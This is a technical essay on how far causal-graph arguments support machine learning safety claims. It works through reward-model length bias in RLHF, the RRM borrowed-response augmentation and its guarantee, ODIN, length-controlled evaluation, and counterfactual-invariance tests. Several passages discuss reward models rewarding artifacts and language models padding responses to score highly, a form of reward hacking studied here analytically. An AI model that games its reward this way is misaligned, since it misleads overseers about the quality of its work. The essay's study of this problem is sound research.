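# How Much Weight Causal Graph Arguments Can Bear in Machine Learning Safety Claims

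## What a causal graph says and how safety claims are drawn from it

A causal graph is a diagram in which nodes represent variables, such as a person's schooling, the dose of a drug or the length of a text, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The usual kind is the directed acyclic graph, or DAG, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams of this sort in the 1920s. Later in the century, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the philosopher Peter Spirtes and others developed them into a formal method for working out the effects of changing one variable from outside.

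Machine learning researchers have borrowed the method to support claims about trained models. A paper on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend) or algorithmic fairness may draw a graph of how the training data was generated, add some assumptions, and derive that a model trained in a certain way ignores a feature it ought to ignore. The conclusion follows if the assumptions hold, but researchers disagree about how strongly the argument supports it when nobody has checked the assumptions or could check them. Some treat the graph as grounds for a guarantee. Others use it to derive tests that a good model must pass but a bad one might also pass. A third group wants proof that the data could settle the question before drawing any conclusion.

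### Missing arrows are the strong claims

In a causal graph, a missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another, while an arrow marks only a possible direct effect, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference*. Researchers who work on text follow the same rule. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), an arrow from X to Y means that X may or may not cause Y. The sociologist Felix Elwert, quoted in *Causal Diagrams* (2018), wrote that missing arrows "represent definitive claims of knowledge", whereas the arrows that are drawn represent the analyst's ignorance.

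An arrow in a causal graph may have strength zero, so a graph with the arrow covers every situation that the graph without it covers, and others too. Adding arrows therefore makes a graph less likely to be wrong, but also less informative. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables fits any data, so it has no testable implications, as Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*.

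*What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) quotes a definition by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins that requires a causal DAG to include every common cause of any two of its variables, measured or not. Under this definition, a graph with three nodes also implies that no fourth variable influences two of them. An unmeasured variable that does so is called a hidden common cause, or latent confounder, and it makes the two variables correlate even if neither affects the other.

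A model of wage discrimination in the textbook by Chernozhukov and colleagues shows how much a conclusion can depend on a missing arrow. The graph has nodes for group (such as sex), human capital, unobserved workplace discrimination and wages. It has no direct arrow from group to wages because the model assumes that groups with equal human capital do not differ in productivity. Under that assumption, the coefficient on group in an ordinary wage regression measures discrimination. With that arrow added, the same coefficient from the same data mixes discrimination with a productivity difference in unknown proportions.

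### Chains, forks and colliders

Reading a causal graph mostly means recognizing three small patterns. The first is a chain, A → B → C, where A affects C through B. For example, rain wets the road, and the wet road causes accidents. Rain and accidents correlate, but among days with equally wet roads, knowing whether it rained doesn't help predict accidents. The second is a fork, A ← B → C, where B affects both A and C. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, and the textbook's suggested explanation is that wealth pays for both science and chocolate. If so, comparing countries of similar wealth would probably make the correlation disappear.

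In a collider, A → B ← C, by contrast, A and C are independent until B is held fixed, which makes them dependent. Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of Hollywood in which talent and friendliness are independent, each with variance one, and celebrity is their sum plus noise. In the whole population, friendliness does not predict talent. Among equally famous people, friendliness still has no effect on talent, but each extra unit of friendliness predicts half a unit less talent, because an unfriendly star probably became famous by acting well.

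The same mechanism can operate when a dataset is built. If inclusion depends on the variables under study, the dataset contains only one level of a collider, whether or not the analyst intended this. In the cartoon, restricting the sample to people with above-average celebrity produces a slope of about minus a quarter. The pattern also appears in real data. In a US study from 1991, babies of smokers had higher mortality overall, but among babies of low birth weight, those of smokers had lower mortality, probably because low birth weight without smoking points to another, more dangerous cause. Similarly, if a company kept only training examples that were long or accurate, its long examples would be less accurate than its short ones.

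The d-separation rule (the d stands for "directional") combines these patterns. It applies to two variables and a set S of other variables that the analyst holds fixed. S blocks a path between the two variables if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in S, or a collider where neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in S. If S blocks every path, it d-separates the two variables.

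### From graph to data, and from data to graph

The Markov condition connects the graph with data: whenever S d-separates two variables in the graph, they are independent in the data once S is fixed. An equivalent statement is that the joint distribution factors into one term per variable, each conditional only on that variable's parents (the nodes with arrows into it):

P(V₁, …, Vₚ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₚ | parents of Vₚ)

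This lets us infer independence from the graph, but not the reverse. Anyone who leaves out an arrow is predicting an independence, which data can refute if all the variables involved are measured.

Many safety arguments require the converse inference, from a model's score being independent of some feature in the data to the feature having no influence on the score. The Markov condition does not justify this inference. *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) gives a three-variable linear example in which X₁ affects X₃ both directly, with strength a₁₃, and through X₂, with strengths a₁₂ and a₂₃. The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃. If a₁₂ and a₂₃ are both 0.5 and a₁₃ is −0.25, the covariance is zero, and X₁ and X₃ are independent in the data even though the graph has an arrow from X₁ to X₃.

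Faithfulness is the assumption that excludes such cases. It is the converse of the Markov condition: every independence in the data is one that the graph implies, so none comes from a cancellation or from one variable being an exact function of others. "There is no arrow, so the data will show independence" uses the Markov condition. "The data show independence, so there is no arrow" uses faithfulness, and anyone who argues in the second form has assumed it, whether or not the paper says so. The standard defence is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence of probability zero if nature drew the strengths at random from a continuous range, though near-cancellation is another matter. (Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, use the word differently: in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) an unfaithful explanation is one that misdescribes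 the computation the network performs.)

More refined experiments on the same variables do not remove the need for such a principle. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) stresses that two graphs can be distinguishable, meaning that some possible dataset fits one and not the other, even when the dataset in hand fits both.

Even assuming faithfulness, independences don't determine the direction of many arrows. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C all imply only that A and C are independent given B. Of the ways to direct these two arrows, only the collider, A → B ← C, implies a different independence. Dawid takes this as a warning against treating the arrows in a graph of independences as causes. He compares them to construction lines in an architect's plan, which help in drawing the house but don't appear in it. Giving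 the arrows causal meaning requires further assumptions about what happens when someone intervenes.

### Interventions and identifiability

An intervention sets a variable from outside. The notation do(A = a) means setting A to a, as distinct from observing that A has that value. On Dawid's definition, A has a causal effect on B if the distribution of B after an intervention on A depends on the value chosen. On the graph, the intervention deletes all arrows into A, because A's usual causes no longer determine it, and leaves everything else unchanged. Leaving everything else unchanged is also an assumption, and Wang and colleagues note that it can fail, for instance if giving patients a treatment changes how they report their symptoms.

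Their running example is a job-training programme A, later employment Y, and a set of background traits L, such as education and motivation, that affect both enrolment and employment. What one observes among the enrolled, and what would happen if everybody enrolled, are two different averages:

- observed: P(Y | A = a) = Σ P(L = l | A = a) · P(Y | A = a, L = l)
- under intervention: P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ P(L = l) · P(Y | A = a, L = l)

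The two lines differ only in their weights. The first weights the traits by how common they are among those who enrolled, who may be unusually motivated, and the second by how common they are in the whole population. An analyst who has measured L can compute the second line without running an experiment, provided L blocks every non-causal path between A and Y.

The computation also needs overlap, or positivity, which means that every relevant combination of features must have some chance of appearing. If no unmotivated person ever enrols, the data provide no basis for estimating how such people would fare in the programme. Overlap concerns the data, and the graph does not show whether it holds.

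A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. The average effect of the training programme is identifiable if the analyst has measured L and has overlap, but not if L is hidden and nothing else is known. Identifiability does not depend on sample size, so it is easy to overlook in a field used to solving problems with more data.

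Interventions concern what happens across a population, while counterfactuals concern what would have happened in one particular case had things gone otherwise. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which you are offered $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip, guess heads, and lose. Heads and tails have the same expected payoff, so intervening on the guess has no effect on average. But given that you guessed heads and lost, you would have won $10,000 by guessing tails. Counterfactual quantities usually take stronger assumptions to identify, and in many cases even a randomised experiment is not enough to identify them.

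### Two explanations of one length bias

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model to those choices, so that it gives a higher score to the response a rater would probably pick, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. This becomes a problem when the score varies with an artifact, meaning a feature of the response, such as length or formatting, that the developer thinks should not affect the score.

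Length is the best-studied artifact. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement in its experiments, and traced the bias mainly to the reward models. In preference datasets, the chosen response is more often the longer one, as is the case for around 60% of chosen responses in the reward-model training data that *RRM* (2024) examines. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF turns a slight skew toward length into a large one.

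Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the time and, for simplicity, that a coin flip decides which response in each pair comes first. At least two processes could produce this win rate.

In the first, raters prefer longer responses. The graph is a single arrow from length to winning, and the longer response has a 60% chance of winning.

In the second, raters do not care about length. One response in each pair, the thorough one, comes from a better grasp of the question. Thoroughness affects both length and winning, but nobody recorded it, so it is a hidden common cause. The thorough response is longer in 75% of pairs and wins in 70%, and length and winning are unrelated given which response is thorough. The longer response wins if it is thorough and the thorough one wins (0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525), or if it is not thorough and the thorough one loses (0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075), so it again wins in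 60% of pairs.

Suppose we pick one of the two responses by coin flip and pad it until it is the longer one, changing nothing else. In the first process, the padded response wins 60% of the time. In the second, padding cuts the arrow from thoroughness to length, and the padded response is the thorough one only half the time, so it wins with probability 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 50%.

In a third process, thoroughness and length go together as before, but raters mildly dislike length. The thorough response wins 75% of the time when it is the longer one and 85% when it is the shorter. The longer response then also wins 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15), but padding a response at random lowers its chance of winning to 45%.

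| | Raters like length | Hidden thoroughness only | Hidden thoroughness, raters dislike length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response longer, and it wins | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| First response longer, and it loses | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| First response shorter, and it wins | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| First response shorter, and it loses | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A response padded at random wins | 60% | 50% | 45% |

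A preference dataset with lengths and outcomes can contain only the first four rows, and they agree exactly. Ten million more comparisons would reproduce the same four numbers, so neither the effect of length nor its sign can be identified from these data. *Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories* (2021) shows more generally that when two variables have a hidden common cause, the effect of an intervention can be determined by carrying it out but not from the observed distribution.

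Another change to the numbers makes faithfulness fail. If the thorough response wins 60% of the time when longer and 80% when shorter, the longer response wins half the time, so length and winning are unrelated in the dataset. A researcher who assumed faithfulness would delete the arrow from length to winning, even though padding a randomly chosen response would cut its chance of winning to 40%.

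The difference matters in practice because a penalty on length removes something the developer objects to in the first process, but can discard a useful clue to quality in the second. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content. Papers on the subject often describe the first process. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) says that raters disproportionately favour longer outputs and that reward models can exploit this tendency. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which trains what it terms causal reward models, attributes the bias to "spurious correlations" but also suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate length with quality. If length itself sways the annotators, the correlation is causal, and it is spurious only in the sense that the developer disapproves of it.

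"Lengthening a response" is also ambiguous, because filler, worked examples and repetition all add words, and raters may react to each differently. The effect of length therefore has a definite value only for a particular kind of lengthening.

A developer who had measured thoroughness could tell the first two processes apart. Among pairs whose first response is the thorough one, the second process gives that response a 70% chance whether it is longer or shorter, which shows that length makes no difference. This comparison requires overlap, because if the thorough response were always the longer one, there would be no short thorough responses to compare with.

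Since nobody measures thoroughness directly, some papers assume a "sufficient statistic" instead. In statistics, the term usually means a function of the data that contains all the data's information about an unknown parameter. For example, the number of heads is sufficient for estimating a coin's bias, because the order of the flips adds no information. Anyone with the data can compute it. The causal papers use the term for a summary of the prompt and responses that is assumed to contain everything relevant to the rater's label. No one has computed or observed this summary.

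### The claims at stake

The most direct safety claim is that a label, or a model, does not depend on an artifact such as response length. For labels, this is a claim about how raters behave, and the 60% figure does not show whether length influences them. The claim is easier to test for a reward model, because the developer can edit a response and score it again. The strictest version of the claim is counterfactual invariance, which means that the model's output for each example would be the same if the artifact had been different. An average effect of zero does not establish invariance. If padding raised a reward model's scores for half of all responses and lowered the rest by the same amount, the average effect would be zero even though length affected every score.

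A second claim is that a predictor will stay accurate under a shift, meaning a change between the data it learned from and the data it is used on. RLHF itself causes a shift, because the language model begins to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Suppose the reward model has learned only to prefer the longer response. Once the language model starts padding responses at random, the reward model still predicts raters' choices 60% of the time in the first process, but its accuracy drops to 50% in the second. Testing on held-out data from the original source would not have revealed this drop in advance.

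Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, produced this failure in image classifiers. They trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which ink hue tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagree with shape-based ones. The paper also proves that, for models with binary variables, if two models both fit everything observed, no method that learns only from observations can bring its worst-case error rate on interventions below half the rate at which the two models disagree. More data of the same kind does not lower this bound if the configurations that would distinguish the models never occur.

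The third kind of claim, that a decision is fair, is usually counterfactual from the start. In a 1996 employment case that Chernozhukov and colleagues quote, a US appeals court said the central question was whether a worker of another race, age or sex, alike in all other respects, would have been treated the same. What "all other respects" includes depends on the graph. If discrimination has already shaped someone's schooling and occupation, holding those fixed leaves out part of the harm. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the raw and adjusted wage gaps measure different things, and that each has a causal interpretation under its own assumptions. Their wage data also have a selection problem because they include only people with jobs. People take jobs only when the offer is good enough, so the sample depends on the outcome under study.

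## The case that a causal graph can justify a guarantee

Developers can test a reward model only for artifacts they have thought of, such as inflated scores for long answers or bullet points. But RLHF steers the language model toward whatever the reward model overrates, including features nobody thought to test. A guarantee derived from a causal graph would cover every artifact at once, provided that the graph is right and training enforces the independences it implies.

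*RRM*, by Tianqi Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applies this plan to reward models. The argument starts with a causal graph, moves to two independences and a recipe for extra training data, and ends with a proposition that no arrow leads from artifacts to the preference label. The first version appeared in September 2024, and ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper for 2025.

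### The graph and its assumptions

The graph has six variables. X is the prompt, Y₁ and Y₂ are the two responses, and C is the preference label, which is 1 if the rater prefers Y₁ and 0 if the rater prefers Y₂. The other two variables, S and A, are not recorded. S, the contextual signal, is a number for how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt than the other. A, the artifact, is a number that depends only on the two responses and summarizes features such as length, bold type and stock openings. Arrows lead from X, Y₁ and Y₂ to S, from Y₁ and Y₂ to A, and from S to C. The graph may also have an arrow from A to C. Liu and colleagues call the hypothesis without this arrow H₀ and the hypothesis with it H₁, and they want a reward model that behaves as H₀ describes.

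S therefore differs from A in that it depends on the prompt. A three-page response to a yes-or-no question fits the prompt poorly, which lowers S. If raters prefer three-page responses whatever the question, that preference acts through A.

Liu and colleagues make three assumptions about these variables. One is that the six variables are faithful to the graph. Another is that

P(C | X, Y₁, Y₂) = P(C | S, A)

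which means that someone who knew S and A could not predict the rater's choice any better by also reading the prompt and the responses. They also assume that S and A are sufficient statistics, S for how well the responses serve the prompt and A for whatever does not depend on the prompt. The equation is absent from the first version of *RRM*, which has only the faithfulness and sufficiency assumptions.

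Some biases fit this scheme badly. A rater may prefer the response that flatters an opinion stated in the prompt. That preference depends on the prompt, so it is not an artifact in the paper's sense. If S absorbs it, a reward model that obeys H₀ perfectly will still reward flattery. The scheme can also exclude a feature that should count, such as safety. In an appendix to *RRM*, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a response's safety can matter regardless of the prompt, which places it under A, with the features they want the model to ignore. They suggest that future versions could use a separate safety model to filter the training data.

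### What ordinary preference data leave open

Proposition 3.1 in *RRM* is that ordinary reward model training cannot always distinguish H₀ from H₁. The proof uses a simple model of the rater:

P(C = 1) = σ(βₛS + βₐA + α + noise)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the β's are the weights on the signal and the artifact. H₀ is true if βₐ is zero, and H₁ is true if βₐ is one.

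Suppose that A and S are perfectly correlated, say A = 2S, and leave out α and the noise. A rater who follows σ(3S) ignores the artifact, while one who follows σ(S + A) is influenced by it. But S + A equals 3S on every pair in the dataset, so both raters make each choice with the same probability, and training a model on those choices cannot distinguish between them. The general proof uses the same substitution with letters in place of the numbers.

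This is a failure of overlap, because the dataset contains no pair in which the better response has less of the artifact. The faithfulness assumption also excludes this case, since one variable is an exact function of another. The thoroughness example reached a similar result from a looser correlation, because nobody had measured thoroughness. The proposition is correct but modest, since it is limited to "not always." Liu and colleagues raise the more practical worry that if 80% of winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

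### Borrowed responses

The remedy starts from two independences that the graph implies under H₀. A and C are independent once the two responses are fixed (R1), and also once S is fixed (R2). From R1, Liu and colleagues take the idea of keeping a pair of responses and changing the prompt, and from R2, the idea of keeping a response that fits its prompt as the winner and varying the loser.

In practice, Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt keeps its own two responses and gets the responses to two other prompts, chosen at random. A prompt about boiling eggs might get two responses about the French Revolution and two about bicycle tyres. The six responses make fifteen pairs, which they label by three rules.

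| Pair shown with the egg prompt | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses are about eggs | 1 | The rater's original choice |
| One is about eggs, the other borrowed | 8 | The egg response wins |
| Both are borrowed | 6 | Tie |

In four of the eight mixed pairs, a response that the rater originally rejected now wins. Liu and colleagues justify this by assuming that a rejected response is still acceptable, since a language model usually wrote it for that prompt.

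Researchers had used text borrowed from other examples to counter artifacts before *RRM*. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) addresses natural language inference, the task of judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Models can often guess the answer from the hypothesis alone. The paper describes swapping in random premises while keeping the old labels, and training the network to become worse at predicting those labels. The *RRM* recipe is more direct because it gives the mismatched examples new labels that any reader would accept.

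With these labels, every response in the dataset wins four times with its own prompt and loses four times with a different prompt across the mixed pairs. A model that scored responses without reading the prompt would therefore do no better than chance on these pairs, on average, whatever feature it relied on. In the tied pairs, any confident preference counts as an error.

Fourteen new pairs for each original would have produced nearly ten million, many of them too easy to teach the model anything. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model first, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. They kept a tied pair only if the ordinary model gave one response a probability of 70% or more. Adding the kept pairs to the roughly 700,000 originals gave a training set of 2.4 million.

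Proposition 3.2 guarantees that if the reward model trains on the original data and the new pairs, "there is no causal edge from A to C" in the graph. The proof is by contradiction. If there were such an edge, A and C would be dependent given the responses, and also given S, so R1 and R2 would fail. But Liu and colleagues built the new pairs to satisfy R1 and R2, so there is no edge. The step from an edge to a dependence uses faithfulness, which rules out cancellation.

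### No need to name the artifact

The procedure doesn't require anyone to measure an artifact or even think of one. Suppose raters favored semicolons and no researcher had noticed. The ordinary reward model would learn this preference, give a higher score to the borrowed response with more semicolons in some of the pairs that should be ties, and be corrected. The procedure uses only data the developer already has, with no new raters or rewritten responses.

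Liu and colleagues present this as the advance over earlier work, which mostly dealt with length. One comparison is with *ODIN* (2024), a method that gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The sum of the two has to predict the raters' choices. An extra training term, in which ρ is the correlation across a batch of examples and L is the number of tokens, pushes the outputs apart:

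|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

Minimising this term drives the quality output's correlation with length toward zero and the length output's toward one. The developer then discards the length output and uses the quality output in RLHF. According to *RRM*, this method is a special case of its framework, with length as a single, observed artifact.

The fit is looser than that, because R2 requires independence between the label and the artifact once S is fixed, whereas the ODIN term penalises any overall correlation. In the earlier example where raters cared only about thoroughness, a reward model that tracked thoroughness perfectly would satisfy R2, but the ODIN term would penalise it because thorough responses tended to be longer. *ODIN* justifies its need for a measured feature by citing a result that separating the underlying factors in data without supervision requires assumptions about both the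 model and the data. The *RRM* framework makes such an assumption by treating an artifact as whatever stays the same when the prompt changes.

The other comparison is with *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation method meant to correct a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' answers to 805 instructions and tends to favour long ones. The method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the identity of the model being judged, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Asking one GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after it.

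Liu and colleagues call the two methods "equivalent", since both learn what the artifact cannot explain, and add that theirs extends to artifacts nobody has observed. But some checks require a measured artifact. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the length correction depends on overlap, because the regression needs some long and some short answers from every model. The benchmark does not check this, but anyone with the answers could by counting words. Nobody can run the same check on A, because A has no recorded values.

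Dubois and colleagues also met the problem of Proposition 3.1 in their setting. If a developer deliberately shortened a model's poor answers, low quality and short length would be perfectly correlated. The data could not show which was responsible for the failures, and the regression could attribute them to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a weak penalty on the length term, so that the regression attributes such failures to the model first. This convention is reasonable, and they openly present it as a choice.

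### From the labels to the model

The argument in this part comes from analyzing the proof of Proposition 3.2, not from a published reply to it. It accepts the graph and all three assumptions, and concerns only the step from the training data to the trained model.

C in the graph is a rater's choice. The raters made their choices before the reward model was trained, so training cannot undo any influence that length had on those choices. Training changes the function that the reward model computes from a prompt and two responses. Proposition 3.2 assumes a condition on how the reward model was trained and concludes something about an arrow into C. For that to be useful to a developer, C would have to mean the model's prediction, and the conclusion would have to be that the prediction does not depend on A once S is fixed. The proof does not establish this, because it never mentions the function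 that the model learns.

The training data also do not satisfy R2 at every value of S, as R2 requires. In the mixed pairs, one response fits the prompt and the other does not, so S is extreme, and the label does not depend on artifacts by construction. In the tied pairs, neither response fits, so S is close to zero, and the label again does not depend on artifacts. Most of the values in between come from the original pairs, in which both responses address the prompt and one does so somewhat better. The 2.4 million training examples include all of these original pairs with the raters' own labels unchanged, and they make up about 29% of the set.

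R1 adds little. Showing the same two responses under a different prompt, with a different label, demonstrates that the prompt matters. It does not demonstrate that the artifact doesn't. (If the responses determine A completely, R1 holds whether or not there is an arrow.)

Suppose a reward model picks the response that fits the prompt if only one does, reports a tie if neither does, and predicts what the raters would say, including any preference for length, if both do. This model agrees with every label rule in the table but keeps the raters' length preference when both responses fit. Developers mostly use reward models on such pairs, because language models in RLHF rarely give responses that don't fit the prompt.

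Training would push a sufficiently flexible model toward this solution. Reward models usually train on a loss that is lowest when the predicted probability for each input equals the frequency of the labels for that input. Off-topic pairs are different inputs from on-topic pairs, so adding them doesn't change the best prediction for on-topic pairs. If raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal on-topic responses 60% of the time, the best prediction for such a pair is 60%, with or without off-topic pairs in the training data.

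So if an ideal learner has unlimited data covering the relevant cases, the new pairs don't change its predictions in those cases. If raters ignore artifacts once S is given, the learner ignores them too, without augmentation. If artifacts sway the raters, the learner reproduces their effect, however many borrowed responses it has seen.

The length balance that Liu and colleagues report in their training data does not close this gap. Winners tended to be longer than losers in the original pairs but were slightly shorter on average in the combined set. Since the combined set includes the original pairs, winners in the added pairs must tend to be shorter. The filter probably explains this, because it keeps the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong, and a model biased toward length will most often err when the on-topic response is the shorter one. The two opposite correlations offset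 each other in the combined set, but a model that can distinguish on-topic pairs from mixed ones can learn both.

### When the guarantee would hold

For a rigid enough model, Proposition 3.2 is close to right. The two raters from the earlier example, one following σ(3S) and the other σ(S + A), are indistinguishable on the original pairs because A = 2S in all of them. A tied pair added to the data can distinguish them if neither response fits the prompt, so that S = 0, but one has more of the artifact, so that A = 2. The first formula predicts 50%, which matches the label, while the second predicts σ(2), or about 88%. Enough ties of this kind would lead the model to the first formula, and the borrowed responses would have supplied the overlap that the original data lacked.

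This works because the formula has a single weight for the artifact, which applies to both on-topic and off-topic pairs. The guarantee therefore also assumes that the model cannot treat artifacts one way when the responses fit the prompt and another way when they don't. Liu and colleagues do not state this assumption, and the network they trained from Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 language model has ample capacity to violate it. The guarantee also requires the original labels to be compatible with a weight of zero. If the raters liked length, and length varied independently of quality, the single weight would be a compromise between the value that fits the original pairs and the value that fits the ties.

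Other researchers at Google DeepMind, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), give a theorem about the learned function itself in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and on causal attributes such as factuality. In their idealised setting, every attribute is either present or absent, changing a causal attribute leaves the spurious ones unchanged, and the learned reward is a quadratic polynomial that may include both kinds. Each extra training pair consists of an answer and a copy with exactly one causal attribute flipped. A regression that limits the total size of the coefficients then recovers the true reward up to a stated error, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes.

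The theorem does not certify the reward model that Srivastava and colleagues trained, because actual reward models are not quadratic polynomials and because they used a language model to write the altered answers, which they describe as approximations to the ideal ones. But a reader can still see what would have to be true of the learned function for the theorem to apply. The theorem would then bound an error, not remove an arrow from the causal graph.

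### The augmentation as a regulariser

Liu and colleagues could reply that no real network is an ideal learner. Many training techniques, called regularisers, make some solutions harder to reach without ruling them out, and the borrowed responses may act as one. A length preference that operates only when both responses fit the prompt is more complicated to learn than one that always operates, and a network that has to suppress the general preference for off-topic pairs may also lose much of it for on-topic pairs. Liu and colleagues also trained for a single pass through the data, which gives the network less opportunity to learn exceptions.

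Before filtering, each prompt has fifteen pairs, one original and fourteen mixed. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the original pairs. It wins half of the mixed pairs on average, counting a tie as half a win. A model given only which response is longer would then predict that the longer one wins with probability (0.6 + 14 × 0.5) / 15, or about 51%. The fully flexible model would still predict 60% for on-topic pairs that differ only in length, where raters like length for its own sake. A real network could predict anything between these figures, and the filter could shift its prediction further. The prediction can't be worked out from the graph because it depends on the network, the optimiser and the mixture of data.

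The published results are compatible with this reply, since language models trained against the robust reward model wrote shorter responses than those trained against the ordinary one. A later paper, *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), also describes the method in weaker terms than Proposition 3.2 does. It lists the method among those that "weaken the causal edge from spurious attributes", as one would expect a regulariser to do.

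If the gap lies in the on-topic pairs, the natural repair is to add on-topic pairs that differ only in the artifact. Srivastava and colleagues, who call the *RRM* augmentation coarse but reuse its off-topic ties, tried this as well. They had a language model rewrite the losing response to match the winner's content while keeping its own style, and labelled the pair a tie. Off-topic ties gave the best average on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, while on-topic ties did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's rankings survive changes that preserve meaning. The second test is closer to the property stated in Proposition 3.2. However, Srivastava and colleagues point out that the rewritten content never matches exactly, so some of the on-topic "ties" are not ties. Borrowed responses avoid this problem because they need no rewriting.

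Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, object that neither ODIN nor the *RRM* method makes controlled changes to length, and that both may suppress variation in style without separating verbosity from content. In their procedure, a language model lengthens or shortens a response while keeping its meaning, and they check whether the reward model reverses its preference. Their pairs come from the same collection of preference data that Liu and colleagues used. For 47% of nearly 50,000 on-topic pairs, most of these changes reversed the reference reward model's preference. Their main comparisons include ODIN but not a model trained with borrowed responses. Running the same check on a reward model before and after the *RRM* augmentation would measure how much of the length preference the borrowed responses remove from on-topic pairs.

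## The case that a causal graph supplies necessary conditions only

In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues inferred a missing arrow from independences in the training data. Other researchers use similar graphs only to reason in the opposite direction. They start with a property they want a model to have, derive from the graph an independence that the property would produce, and test the model for that independence. A model that fails the test lacks the property, but one that passes may lack it too.

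Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for text classifiers in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, aiming to make stress tests more rigorous. In a stress test, a developer changes something irrelevant in the input and checks whether the output changes. For example, a sentiment classifier for restaurant reviews should give the same result for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". But many such changes are hard to automate, such as reversing the sentiment of a whole document while leaving everything else alone. A test derived from a graph needs only ordinary data with the irrelevant factor recorded.

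### Counterfactual invariance and two graphs

Let X be the text, Y the label, f(X) the model's prediction and Z the factor that should not matter. X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. The predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′ and for practically every example.

Veitch and colleagues divide the text into an unaffected part, which Z does not influence; an irrelevant part, which responds to Z but has no causal link with Y; and a shared part, which has causal links with both. No one has to specify what each part consists of, such as topic or tone. A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on the unaffected part. That part always exists if Z is discrete, though it may contain nothing useful.

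The graph depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. When shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful, the text causes the label. Z might be the review's sentiment, which can affect the votes through the shared part, since an enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail. When film reviewers write to explain a star rating, the label causes the text, so the problem is anti-causal. Z might then be the film's genre. If replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" changes the predicted rating, the model has probably learned to use genre.

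Z and Y can also correlate for reasons outside the text. Product type would be a hidden common cause if books attracted both more positive reviews and more generous voters. Selection would link genre and rating if the dataset included only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies got that many but only excellent horror films did. The association is "purely spurious" if, given Z, the part of the text that Z doesn't affect contains all the text's information about Y.

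### The signatures

An invariant predictor depends only on the unaffected part, so every independence that holds for this part also holds for the predictor. These independences follow from the graphs by d-separation (Theorem 3.2).

| Direction | Link between Y and Z outside the text | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Hidden common cause, selection or both | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
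| Text causes label | Hidden common cause allowed, no selection | f(X) independent of Z |
| Text causes label, association purely spurious | Selection allowed, no hidden common cause | f(X) independent of Z given Y |

In the anti-causal graph, every open path from the unaffected part to Z passes through Y, and holding Y fixed blocks it. When the text causes the label, Y is a collider between the unaffected part and Z, so the two are independent as long as nobody conditions on Y. Selection that depends on Y does condition on something downstream of it. Holding Y itself fixed then restores independence, but only if Z has no other route into Y, which is why the last row has extra conditions. (In fairness research, the two independences are called demographic parity and equalized odds.)

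The two signatures conflict. Suppose Y and Z are binary and correlated, and f(X) is independent of Z given Y. Then

P(f | Z = z) = P(f | Y = 1) · P(Y = 1 | Z = z) + P(f | Y = 0) · P(Y = 0 | Z = z)

The weights on the right change with z. The left side can stay the same only if f has the same distribution for both labels, which would make f useless as a predictor. So a developer has to choose one signature, and the choice depends on the graph.

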